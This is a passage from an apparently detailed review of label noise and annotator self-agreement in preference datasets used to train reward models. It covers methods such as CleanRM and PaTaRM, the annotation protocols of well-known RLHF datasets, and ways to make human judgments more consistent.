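The researchers also tried moving labels one point up or down the scale, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench score was 0.846, no worse than with the original labels. Errors about the strength of a preference seem to matter far less than errors about its direction.

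The scores for individual categories vary too much to support finer conclusions. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 0.619 with half its labels random but 0.724 with three-quarters random. With every label random, it still scored 0.668. It could not have learned anything from those labels, so that accuracy must come from its earlier training or from luck. The researchers tested only their own method with corrupted labels, so the results don't show that it is more robust than a standard reward model.

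#### When noise seemed to help

Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found in *PaTaRM* that flipping some labels improved their reward model, a language model that writes an assessment of a response against a list of criteria, then scores it. The model assesses each response in a pair several times. Training rewards an assessment of the chosen response if it gives a score above the rejected response's average, and an assessment of the rejected response if it gives a score below the chosen response's average.

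The model's best RewardBench score during training was higher with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with the original labels. A standard Bradley–Terry model's best score fell steadily as more labels were flipped. Jian and colleagues suggest that mild noise breaks superficial patterns that the model would otherwise exploit. However, the best score depends partly on luck and tends to be higher when scores fluctuate more during training. Comparing average scores over several training runs would be a better test.

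When half the labels were flipped, the standard model's accuracy fell to chance, while PaTaRM's dropped and then recovered. The flipped labels contained no information about which response was better, so they can't explain the recovery. Jian and colleagues credit the model's training method and the ranking ability it had already acquired from an earlier stage of training. The underlying language models could judge responses well even before that stage. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, scored 78.1% on RewardBench without any reward training. The recovery therefore shows that a model can retain an ability it already had, but it doesn't show that a model can learn from uninformative labels.

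### Correcting for noise during training

CleanRM, the method from Pan and colleagues that uses a few trusted labels to estimate error rates item by item, tries to undo the damage during training. It works with judgments of single responses as good or bad, not comparisons, and has four steps:

1. A small network reads each response and estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that a good response has the label "bad", and ν, the chance that a bad response has the label "good".
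2. The method uses these rates to adjust each recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

3. It compares the adjusted labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. A match costs more if the two texts have different meanings or if their labels differ. The network changes its error rates to reduce the total cost, so adjusted labels move toward the trusted labels of similar responses.
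4. The reward model trains on the original labels with a corrected loss like the one in *Provably Robust DPO*, but with a separate rate for each type of error. If ℓ₁ is the loss for the label "good" and ℓ₀ is the loss for "bad", the corrected loss for a recorded "good" is

$$\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The formula for a recorded "bad" swaps the roles of the two losses and the two rates.

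Suppose a certain response would be mislabeled "bad" 20% of the time if it were good (μ = 0.2), and mislabeled "good" 10% of the time if it were bad (ν = 0.1). A recorded "good" becomes 1.29 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.14. If the response is good, the adjusted labels average exactly 1 before rounding (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14). If it is bad, they average 0. In the same way, the corrected loss averages to the loss on the true labels, provided the estimated rates are right.

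Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels as trusted and flipped some of the others, with a probability that depended on the item. They report R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model explains. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
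|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using one error rate for the whole dataset reduced the HelpSteer result from 0.343 to 0.100, so most of the benefit came from estimating rates item by item. This is partly because the researchers made the error rates differ between items in the test. By another measure, the average absolute error, some competing methods did better than CleanRM on every dataset.

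The gains carried over to reinforcement learning. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B to be safer, its score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, was 0.665 without correction, 0.749 with the best competing method and 0.794 with CleanRM. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on all of the correct labels or one trained only on the trusted 5%, so it's hard to tell how much of the damage from corrupted labels CleanRM repaired, or how much of the benefit came from having some good labels.

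CleanRM also assumes that each response has one true label. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. They suppose the true preference is for practical help, so an annotator who values empathy counts as a source of noise. The trusted labels also need to be stable. If experts would change their answers on close calls, the method is calibrated to labels they might not give again. Extending CleanRM to comparisons is still future work.

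SelectiveRM, another method from Pan and colleagues, needs no trusted labels. It ignores a set share of the training examples, those whose labels conflict most with the model's scores for similar responses. R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The share to ignore should roughly match the share of wrong labels, so developers still need a rough estimate of the latter. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. A habit of favoring long responses is one such pattern, because the labels on similar long responses would be consistent with one another.

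### Where the 39% noise estimate comes from

Pan and colleagues motivate SelectiveRM with estimates of the noise in public datasets, including 39.0% for HH-RLHF. They used Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags items that seem likely to be mislabeled. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items. Nobody repeated a judgment or checked the flagged labels against a known answer, so the figure measures conflict between the labels and a model's predictions.

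The number of items is exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in Wu's experiment, so the program apparently judged each response separately, as either "chosen" or "rejected". This would be a further problem, because those labels make sense only within a pair. A mediocre response can be chosen if the alternative is worse.

Suppose every label is correct and the program knows each response's quality exactly. If the quality of one response in a pair is independent of the other's, both are below the median a quarter of the time, and the chosen response then looks like a rejected one. Both are above the median another quarter of the time, and the rejected response then looks like a chosen one. The program would therefore contradict 25% of these correct labels.

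A realistic model would do worse. If a model's scores for chosen and rejected responses follow bell curves of equal width, and it ranks 67% of pairs correctly, as Wu's clean model does, it would misjudge about 38% of responses seen alone. Cleanlab doesn't flag every contradiction, so this may be close to 39% only by coincidence. But the calculation shows that a figure of this size doesn't require many bad labels.

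The other estimates fit this explanation. The three datasets with low estimates, between 1.4% and 6.1%, contain ratings or severity levels for individual responses, while the two with high estimates, HH-RLHF and SHP, consist of comparisons. The difference may reflect the format more than the quality of the labels. Random errors at the estimated rate are also hard to reconcile with Wu's results. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, no model could predict more than 61% of them, yet Wu's small clean model predicted about 67%.

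### Artificial flips and human inconsistency

Random flips affect all pairs equally, but people seldom change their answers on clear pairs. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) illustrates the difference with two models of an imperfect annotator. In one, the annotator answers some questions at random and the rest with full care. In the other, imperfect attention multiplies the margin between the two responses in every pair by a number between 0 and 1.

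Suppose one annotator answers half of all questions at random, and another judges every pair as if its margin were half as large. On a close pair with a margin of 0.5, both choose the better response 56% of the time. On a clear pair with a margin of 4, the first chooses it 74% of the time and the second 88%. The flip experiments simulate the first annotator, but the kidney study's participants were more like the second, because they almost never changed their answers on easy pairs.

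An annotator's self-agreement can't be converted directly into a flip rate, because someone with mild preferences on every pair can have the same self-agreement as someone who is certain about some pairs and guesses on the rest. Wu suggests that unstable labels could bring a dataset close to the flip rate at which margins halve, but that rate counts only the flips deliberately added to labels that were already unstable.

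Many human errors are also systematic, such as a preference for the first or the longer response. None of these experiments flipped labels to favor a particular position or length, so they don't measure how much such biases harm reward models.

A more direct test would train reward models on comparisons for which annotators' self-agreement is known, but no published study appears to have done this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used its retest to choose pairs for testing models, not for training them. Gooding and Mansoor's training study comes closest, but they sorted pairs by agreement between annotators.

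One study's results suggest that selecting labels by reliability changes what a reward model learns as well as how accurate it is. The study compared a model trained on high-agreement pairs with one trained on pairs with a range of agreement, using the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of summaries. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly with ratings of factual consistency (0.75 against 0.35), but less strongly with ratings of coherence (0.35 against 0.54) and relevance (0.51 against 0.74). Keeping only the pairs that people judge consistently could therefore remove information about qualities that are harder to judge.

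Sorting comparisons by agreement between annotators also can't distinguish people who firmly disagree from people whose answers might change if they were asked again. In one of Gooding and Mansoor's examples, 22 annotators split evenly between two summaries of a question about a road trip, and the split could have either cause.

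## What annotation protocols measure and report

The documents that describe well-known preference datasets explain how researchers recruited, trained and checked their annotators, but the agreement figures they publish compare annotators with one another or with the researchers, not with their own earlier judgments. Companies may have measured this self-agreement and kept the results private.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

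Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, described an unusually careful protocol. The team, from OpenAI, had people compare short summaries of Reddit posts and later released 64,832 of the comparisons. The process worked like this:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired annotators, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.
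2. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators stayed on if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
3. Before comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. They then used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better.
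4. Most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used the pool to measure agreement and showed annotators where they had disagreed.
5. The researchers occasionally did the comparisons too, calculated how often each annotator agreed with them, and dismissed the lowest performers.

Annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. On a separate subset, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement among researchers reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed, but discussion can bring two people to the same answer without making either more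 likely to give it again. The comparisons between annotators and researchers excluded pairs where either person was indifferent, which removed many close calls.

Where enough annotators had judged the same pair, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This gain is much closer to what widespread mild disagreement would produce than to what would happen if annotators were certain about some pairs and guessed on the rest. In that second case, majority voting would have gained nothing. If annotators and researchers all favored the same option 83% of the time on every pair, a single annotator would match a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three would match 78% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the minority answers come from particular people with a different view or from occasional variation in anyone's judgment.

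Stiennon and colleagues worried about change over time, which they called "labeler drift". In most batches, they included comparisons between human-written summaries and those from an early version of the model, and they tracked how often annotators preferred one kind to the other. The rate stayed roughly constant. This is a good check for a shift in the group's standards, but it can't detect individual inconsistency. If an annotator picks the model's summary in 40 of 100 pairs in January and in 40 of the same 100 pairs in June, the two sets of 40 could be identical, giving a self-agreement of 100%, or have no pairs in common, giving 20%.

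In their description of data collection, Stiennon and colleagues report neither self-agreement nor whether they randomized which summary came first. They usually collected one label per pair to get through more comparisons. Discarding low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, and excluding annotators with low agreement didn't help.

### Conversations with a chatbot

InstructGPT's annotators worked on a much wider range of tasks, from brainstorming to answering factual questions. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. Part of the test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers when ranking responses and when flagging sensitive content, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement for each. The contractors then received training and written instructions, and could ask questions in a shared chat room.

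The researchers hired a second group from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to see whether the model would also please people who had not helped to train it. The screened annotators agreed with one another less often than the members of this second group did (72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3%), although the two groups may have judged different material.

Two details of the protocol would complicate any retest. Annotators put helpfulness first when labeling the training data but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so an annotator who followed both sets of instructions correctly could reverse a preference for a response that fully answered a dangerous question. The interface also encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped these ties before training the reward model. A retest without the ties would probably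 show more consistency than one that included them, because people are least consistent on close calls.

The interface also asked annotators to rate each response from 1 to 7 before ranking the whole set. The same person therefore judged each response twice within minutes, in two formats. Comparing the ratings with the ranking would reveal some contradictions, but not how often the annotator would give the same ranking a second time.

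Anthropic took a less controlled approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), largely leaving crowdworkers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The crowdworkers held conversations with a model and, at each turn, chose one of two possible replies to continue with. They picked the more helpful and honest reply when collecting data on helpfulness, and the more harmful one when trying to provoke bad behavior.

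"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Bai et al., 2022) describes selecting crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. The researchers thought that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also have better judgment. When they later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with OpenAI's results. They had hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

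They also noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. This is a validity problem, which a retest wouldn't detect.

At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's comparison data. If that share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons Anthropic describes, each of the 20 made about 6,500 on average. Showing each of them 100 pairs they had already judged would have added 2,000 comparisons, a little over 1% of the total, and would have measured the self-agreement of the people who made most of the comparisons.

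| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels per pair | Usually one, plus a shared pool | Usually one, taken from a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | One choice at each turn of a conversation |
| Close calls | Nine-point confidence scale | Ties encouraged, then dropped before training | Weakest preferences dropped, no ties kept |
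| Training | Paid practice with feedback from researchers | Training, written instructions and a chat room | Mostly the annotators' own intuitions |
| Screening | Speed and agreement with researchers | Test that included agreement with researchers | Platform qualifications and spot checks of writing |

### New responses in every round

Meta also favored variety. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that annotators simply chose between two responses, mainly so that Meta could collect more varied prompts. As the model improved, its responses became unlike those the reward model had learned from, so Meta collected new comparisons using the latest model before each further stage of training.

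*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of preference annotation. Annotators compared two responses from different models and could then edit the one they preferred, so some prompts have three responses, ranked edited, chosen, rejected. The edited response seems to rank first because edits are assumed to improve responses. If nobody compared the edited version with the original, that part of the ranking isn't a comparison judgment, so there is no self-agreement to measure.

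These developers all had a sensible reason to prefer new pairs, since a second answer to an old question usually improves a reward model less than an answer to a new one, and pairs from an outdated model may no longer be useful for training. But measuring reliability requires repeating only a small part of the dataset. With 400 repeated pairs, a quarter of one percent of Anthropic's comparisons, a self-agreement rate of around 72% would have a margin of error of about four points, if we treat the pairs as independent.

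### Published agreement figures

Later projects also report agreement between annotators. *Safe RLHF* (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately, and compared their agreement with that of crowdworkers who gave one overall preference. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, had people label 300 pairs, allowing ties, to check AI models' labels. Its human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time, above the 60% to 75% often quoted for preference data.

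The last column of this table corrects for chance using Bennett's S:

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
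| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Annotators with researchers | About 63% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness | Annotators with each other | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety | Annotators with each other | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Annotators with each other | 61.7% | 0.23 |
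| *TaP* | Annotators with each other, ties allowed | Nearly 80% | About 0.70 |

*TaP*'s corrected score assumes that a guesser would choose a tie a third of the time. If people hardly ever chose ties, the score would be closer to 0.6. The scores for InstructGPT treat every judgment as a two-way choice, although its annotators could also record ties.

These scores are low by the standards of content analysis. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) cites Krippendorff's advice to treat labels as unreliable when alpha, his chance-corrected measure of agreement, is below 0.667. When annotators choose between two equally common options, that threshold corresponds to about 83% raw agreement. But the paper also calls such thresholds arbitrary and notes that low agreement can simply mean the task is subjective. Preferences between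 two poems, for example, would probably fall below the threshold even if every annotator always repeated their own choice.

### Why these figures can't stand in for self-agreement

Agreement between annotators does say something about self-agreement, because two people can't reliably match each other if their own answers are erratic. Suppose one annotator chooses response A with probability p and another does so with probability q. If all their answers are independent, then for that pair

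$$\text{inter-annotator agreement} = \text{average self-agreement} - (p-q)^2$$

If one annotator picks response A over response B 90% of the time, another picks it 60% of the time, and each choice is independent, they agree with each other 58% of the time. When the comparison is repeated, the first matches their own earlier choice 82% of the time and the second 52%, an average of 67%. The nine-point gap is the square of the difference between their probabilities (0.3² = 0.09). Because a square can't be negative, average self-agreement is at least as high as inter-annotator agreement.

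The 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's annotators is therefore a lower limit on their self-agreement under these assumptions. Self-agreement would be 72.6% if, on every pair, all annotators had the same probability of preferring a given response. A second answer from the same annotator would then be as informative as one from someone new. Self-agreement would be 100% if each annotator had fixed preferences and any two annotators had opposite preferences on 27.4% of pairs. Asking the same person again would then add no information, and a single reward model would have to average over fixed disagreements between people.

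No standard correction converts agreement between annotators into an annotator's agreement with themselves. The annotators who relabeled short texts after two weeks matched themselves about 8 percentage points more often than they matched each other. For the contested choices between kidney patients, the gap was 20 to 30 points. Adding these gaps to the 72.6% agreement between annotators gives estimates of self-agreement from about 80% to more than 100%.

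Even the lower limit can fail if conditions change between the two showings. For example, annotators who always click the left-hand response will reverse their choice if the sides are swapped. Abercrombie and colleagues expected high agreement between people to coincide with low self-agreement only rarely, such as when annotators make systematic errors or public attitudes shift between sessions. A shared habit of choosing one side would be a systematic error, which is one reason to record which side each response was on.

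Annotator training also affects agreement figures. Stiennon's team showed annotators the researchers' answers and kept the annotators who tended to match them. This should raise agreement between annotators, whether they learn to judge summaries well or just learn the same shortcut.

*TaP*'s results allow a slightly tighter estimate. The highest agreement between a human and an AI model was 90.33%. If the model always gives the same answer to a given pair, a person with a 90.33% chance of matching it on every pair would repeat at least 82% of their own answers. The figure would be higher if the chance varied from pair to pair. This inference applies only to repeats under the same conditions, and luck may have inflated the estimate because it uses the highest of several results. *TaP* presents the high agreement as evidence that AI labels reflect human preferences. It also reports that AI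 models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but they may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

### How often papers report reliability

The gap in these documents is typical of research on language technology. Abercrombie and colleagues found 56 papers reporting self-agreement, less than 0.1% of the 80,000 in the archive they searched. Machine translation dominates the list, and the other topics include grammar, word meaning, emotion and automatic grading. Only one paper is on abusive language. Authors who explained why they had repeated judgments usually mentioned quality control, and none suggested that a person's inconsistency might be informative. Researchers in physiotherapy and speech pathology, however, often report how well examiners agree with themselves.

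The percentage understates how often papers with human annotation report self-agreement, because many papers in the archive don't involve annotators. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 3,000 papers from major language-processing venues and found analyzable human annotation in 1,085, or 36%. If that share applied to the whole archive, about 0.2% of papers with human annotation would report self-agreement. This estimate is rough because the sample covers only recent papers from the main venues.

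For their main audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2025 for phrases such as "human evaluation" and examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. They used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details. On 72 test tasks that people had labeled and discussed, the model matched the final labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two people had agreed before the discussion.

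The earlier audit by Klie and colleagues covered 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 298 used human annotators and another 16 used people only to check automatic labels. The two audits found similar gaps:

| Detail | Klie and colleagues, share of papers | Kunilovskaya and colleagues, share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator training | 18% | 18.7% |
| A measure of agreement between annotators | 52% | About 40% |
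| Guidelines | 60% describe or publish some form of them | 34.1% release them in usable detail |
| Self-agreement | No category | No category |

The 40% is the share left after excluding the 1,605 of 2,667 tasks for which the breakdown lists no agreement measure. Some of those tasks had only one annotator or asked people to write text, so an agreement measure wouldn't apply. The earlier and newer audits count different things, one papers and the other tasks, so their figures don't show that reporting has become worse. Within the newer audit, reporting improved. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with annotator training rose from 12.9% to 21.0%, and the share with an agreement measure from about 34% to 42%.

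These averages may not describe preference datasets well, since only about 13% of the tasks in the newer audit involved comparisons or rankings. The audit found that researchers document annotation less thoroughly when they use it to evaluate AI models than to build a dataset, and comparisons of AI responses can serve either purpose.

Neither audit can show how often researchers repeat questions to the same annotator. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded 26 features of each task, and the closest to this is whether the researchers filtered out poor work. Their instructions to the AI model list "gold or repeat questions" and attention checks as examples of such filtering. A team that repeated questions to catch careless annotators would get the same "yes" as a team that only used attention checks. If a team used the repeats to dismiss annotators and never published the results, readers would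 not know how often the remaining annotators agreed with themselves.

Klie and colleagues recommend aiming for stability, Krippendorff's term for consistent labeling over time, and they list carelessness, distraction, tiredness, changed guidelines and learning through practice as threats to it. But their table of quality-control methods doesn't include a way to measure it. Their own audit relied on one person, who read the papers in several rounds and used the later rounds to correct earlier labels. Self-agreement is the only kind of agreement a study can measure with a single annotator, and the audit could have measured it by comparing labels between rounds.

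### Which datasets could reveal self-agreement

To calculate self-agreement from a released dataset, researchers need a code that identifies each annotator across sessions and at least two separate answers from that person to the same pair. They also need the original answers, not a majority vote. Knowing when the annotator gave each answer and which response was on the left would help them interpret any changes.

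Test-retest reliability cannot be measured from data in the usual format, which marks one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", because it doesn't identify the annotator. The format also omits how strong the preference was and where each response was displayed.

Ordinary data cleaning also removes many accidental repeats. Ouyang and colleagues discarded prompts that began with the same long passage as another prompt, and Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from a collection of Reddit posts. Both steps make sense for training because duplicates waste effort and can leak test material into the training data. Anthropic discouraged its crowdworkers from repeating themselves, so two of their conversations would rarely produce the same pair of replies.

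PRISM is more useful than most datasets because it links answers to individual participants and contains some accidental repeats, such as the identical replies to "Hello". But those repeats involve ratings of single responses, so to measure self-agreement on comparisons, researchers would have to find participants who happened to see the same two responses together more than once. PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts.

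The 64,832 comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues could be used to calculate test-retest reliability only if some annotators judged the same pair twice and the data identify those annotators. The researchers don't report whether anyone received the same pair from the shared pool more than once. Some pairs did go to several annotators. In one published example, about a bride-to-be anxious about trying on wedding dresses, four annotators chose one summary and three chose the other. A second judgment from each of the seven would show how much of the split came from people who might have changed their minds.

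## What has been shown to make judgments more consistent

Researchers have tried many ways to make annotators more consistent, but they usually measure success by how often annotators agree with one another. Keeping only strong preferences is the only method for comparisons of AI responses that has support from asking the same people twice. It works by discarding the other labels, so the annotators' own judgments don't become steadier.

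### Clearer instructions

Annotators may disagree because the instructions leave them to decide which faults matter. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) had this problem while building *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test for reward models that judge answers about images. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct and, for some prompts, which of two responses was better. In early pilots, some annotators objected to debatable details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't make it clear. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what counted as major.

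The share of correctness judgments on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. When all three didn't agree on these yes-or-no judgments, two of them still did, so average agreement between two annotators rose from 74% to 83%. For comparisons, the share without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. The paper doesn't define disagreement here, but it is unlikely to mean that all three annotators gave different answers, because people guessing at random among the three options would avoid that 78% of the time.

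Yasunaga and colleagues compared successive pilots rather than parallel groups using the old and new instructions, so practice or easier material could explain part of the gain. The new instructions also changed the question by telling annotators to overlook small problems. That makes sense when checking facts, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two poems that contain no errors.

The pilots didn't measure how often people repeated their own judgments. When Jenke and King improved the wording of survey questions, people were no more likely to give the same answer twice, so a change that increases agreement between people may not make each person more consistent.

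### Judging separate criteria first

A person weighing several qualities at once may give them different weights each time. Scoring each quality before making an overall choice might prevent this. Quan (2024) tested this in *DMoERM* on 200 pairs of AI-written texts, divided at random into two groups. For one group, three annotators simply chose the better text. For the other, they first scored how well each text followed the request, how expressive and readable it was, how rich its content was and how logical it was.

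Agreement was higher on the separate criteria than on the direct choices, and scoring the criteria first also raised agreement on the final choice. The text doesn't give the size of the increase. With 100 pairs in each group and agreement near 70%, a difference of up to about nine percentage points could be due to chance.

Newer studies suggest that the benefit depends on the criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing between responses matched the benchmark's labels 92.0% of the time using criteria written by people, but only 61.0% with criteria written by an AI model. Everyone used one set or the other, so the test doesn't show how well they would have done without criteria.

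Grading on separate criteria doesn't always produce more agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), people grading students' answers agreed more on an overall grade than on individual criteria. Agreement reached a tentatively acceptable level for only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring documents against criteria could replace comparing them. They had an AI model write legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. Fifty-one lawyers then either compared the documents in pairs or scored each one against a detailed list of criteria. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons, while the scores put the documents in the right order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, and scoring one document took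 4.7. On about three-quarters of the individual criteria, documents of different quality received the same score.

People can also rate two items side by side and then choose between them. *SAM Audio* (2025), which describes a model for isolating sounds in recordings, reports that this method produced more agreement between people than ratings or comparisons alone, but took about two minutes per item instead of one. The same money would pay for comparisons by two people, and the paper doesn't test which option gives better labels. None of these studies had people repeat their judgments to test whether criteria raised self-agreement.

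### Discussion

Discussion can correct an oversight, because one annotator may have noticed an error that another missed. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators with doctoral training rank long research reports written by AI systems. They agreed 63% of the time when working alone, and about 85% after discussing the cases where their rankings differed. The researchers discarded cases that the group still couldn't settle.

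The 85% no longer measures independent agreement, because an annotator who changed sides may have seen a real mistake or may have given in to the majority. Liu and colleagues also discarded some cases because they thought each report might have its own strengths, so a reward model using the remaining data would be trained on few examples of such trade-offs.

Liu and colleagues did not ask the annotators to rank the same reports alone a few weeks later, along with others they had never discussed. Such a test could show whether discussion has a lasting effect.

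### Keeping only strong preferences

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones (73.9% against 58.6%), though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers therefore kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. This left 291 (35%) of the 821 usable judgments. Of the 821, 673 favored one response and 148 were ties.

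The overall self-agreement of 68.0% probably overstates how stable the full dataset was. Strong preferences made up 61% of the pairs that people repeated, but only 43% (291) of the 673 judgments that favored a response, assuming the 291 include every strong preference. If the repeated pairs had contained the same share of strong preferences as the full dataset, self-agreement would have been about 65%, and keeping only strong preferences would raise it by about nine points.

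Filtering out slight preferences may discard roughly a third of the information in the labels. Corrected for chance, self-agreement is 0.48 for strong preferences and 0.17 for slight ones. If these scores indicate how much information each label carries, the 291 strong preferences carry about 139 units and the 382 slight ones about 66. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on only 29 repeats of slight preferences.

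Giving slight preferences less weight, instead of discarding them, would preserve some of the information they carry. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing low-confidence labels made their reward model less accurate, which is another reason to keep them.

### Tie options

A tie option spares annotators from guessing when they see no difference, but it also requires them to decide whether a difference is large enough to count.

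Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared two ways of asking crowdworkers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. One required a choice, and the other let workers call the pages equivalent. The study used 12 queries with 12 pages each, and at least three workers judged every pair of pages for each query. They combined the workers' answers and compared them with grades from TREC, a long-running program that evaluates search engines with trained judges.

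| | Choice required | Tie allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers, corrected for chance | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Sets of three pages with logically consistent answers | 96% | 75% |
| Combined answer matches the trained judges* | 81% | 62% |
| Combined answer is a tie* | – | 31% |
| Combined answer is the opposite of the trained judges'* | 19% | 7% |

*Only pairs in which the trained judges graded one page higher.

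Workers agreed much less when they could choose a tie, and Hui and Berberich conclude that ties lower the quality of the judgments. But the tie option cut the share of reversed answers from 19% to 7%. With ties allowed, a combined answer that favored one page was right about 90% of the time, compared with 81% when workers had to choose. Reversed labels may harm a reward model more than missing ones, so the lower agreement isn't necessarily a disadvantage.

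Requiring a choice still collected some real information along with the noise. Assuming the tie option didn't change answers to the other pairs, workers who had to choose would have been right on a little over 60% of the pairs that other workers called ties, which is better than guessing.

Workers disagreed mostly about what counts as a tie. When Hui and Berberich compared only whether workers had chosen a tie or a side, agreement fell to 0.073, close to chance. The logical inconsistencies also involved ties. If page A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, a worker may notice neither difference and call both pairs ties, but can still reasonably prefer A to C.

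Annotators also differ in how readily they declare ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual annotators' share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Those who used more ties agreed less with the group. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but the same correlation could arise if some people were more willing to admit that they had no preference.

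Dropping the ties afterward mainly removes close calls. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reported a tie rate of 11.4% for the typical pair of models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI models, and 21.1% for closely matched pairs. In simulations, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) found that counting each tie as half a vote for each side narrowed the confidence intervals but made differences look smaller than they were.

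Suppose 69% of people would choose A over B if ties were not allowed, but when ties are allowed, they report a preference only if their impressions of the two items differ by at least one standard deviation. In Thurstone's model, 31% would then choose A, 7% would choose B and 62% would report a tie. Splitting the ties evenly would give A 62% instead of 69%.

None of these studies tested whether a tie option changes self-agreement.

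### More annotators and best-worst scaling

Combining several people's answers can make a label more stable if those people share at least a mild preference, though it doesn't make any individual more consistent. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The paper doesn't compare the combined labels with a single expert's, so it doesn't test whether combining answers made the labels more stable.

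It also treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on a model's accuracy and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, is close to that limit. By the formula for accuracy ceilings, 71.4% agreement allows a ceiling of 71% to 83% for predicting one expert's choice, and the ceiling could be as high as 92% if the test labels are majority votes.

Best-worst scaling gets more information from each annotator. The annotator sees several responses, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best of four responses and D is the worst, those choices determine the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but B and C. The annotator doesn't have to make fine distinctions between the middle responses. But because the five results come from two choices, one mistake about the best response can affect several pairs.

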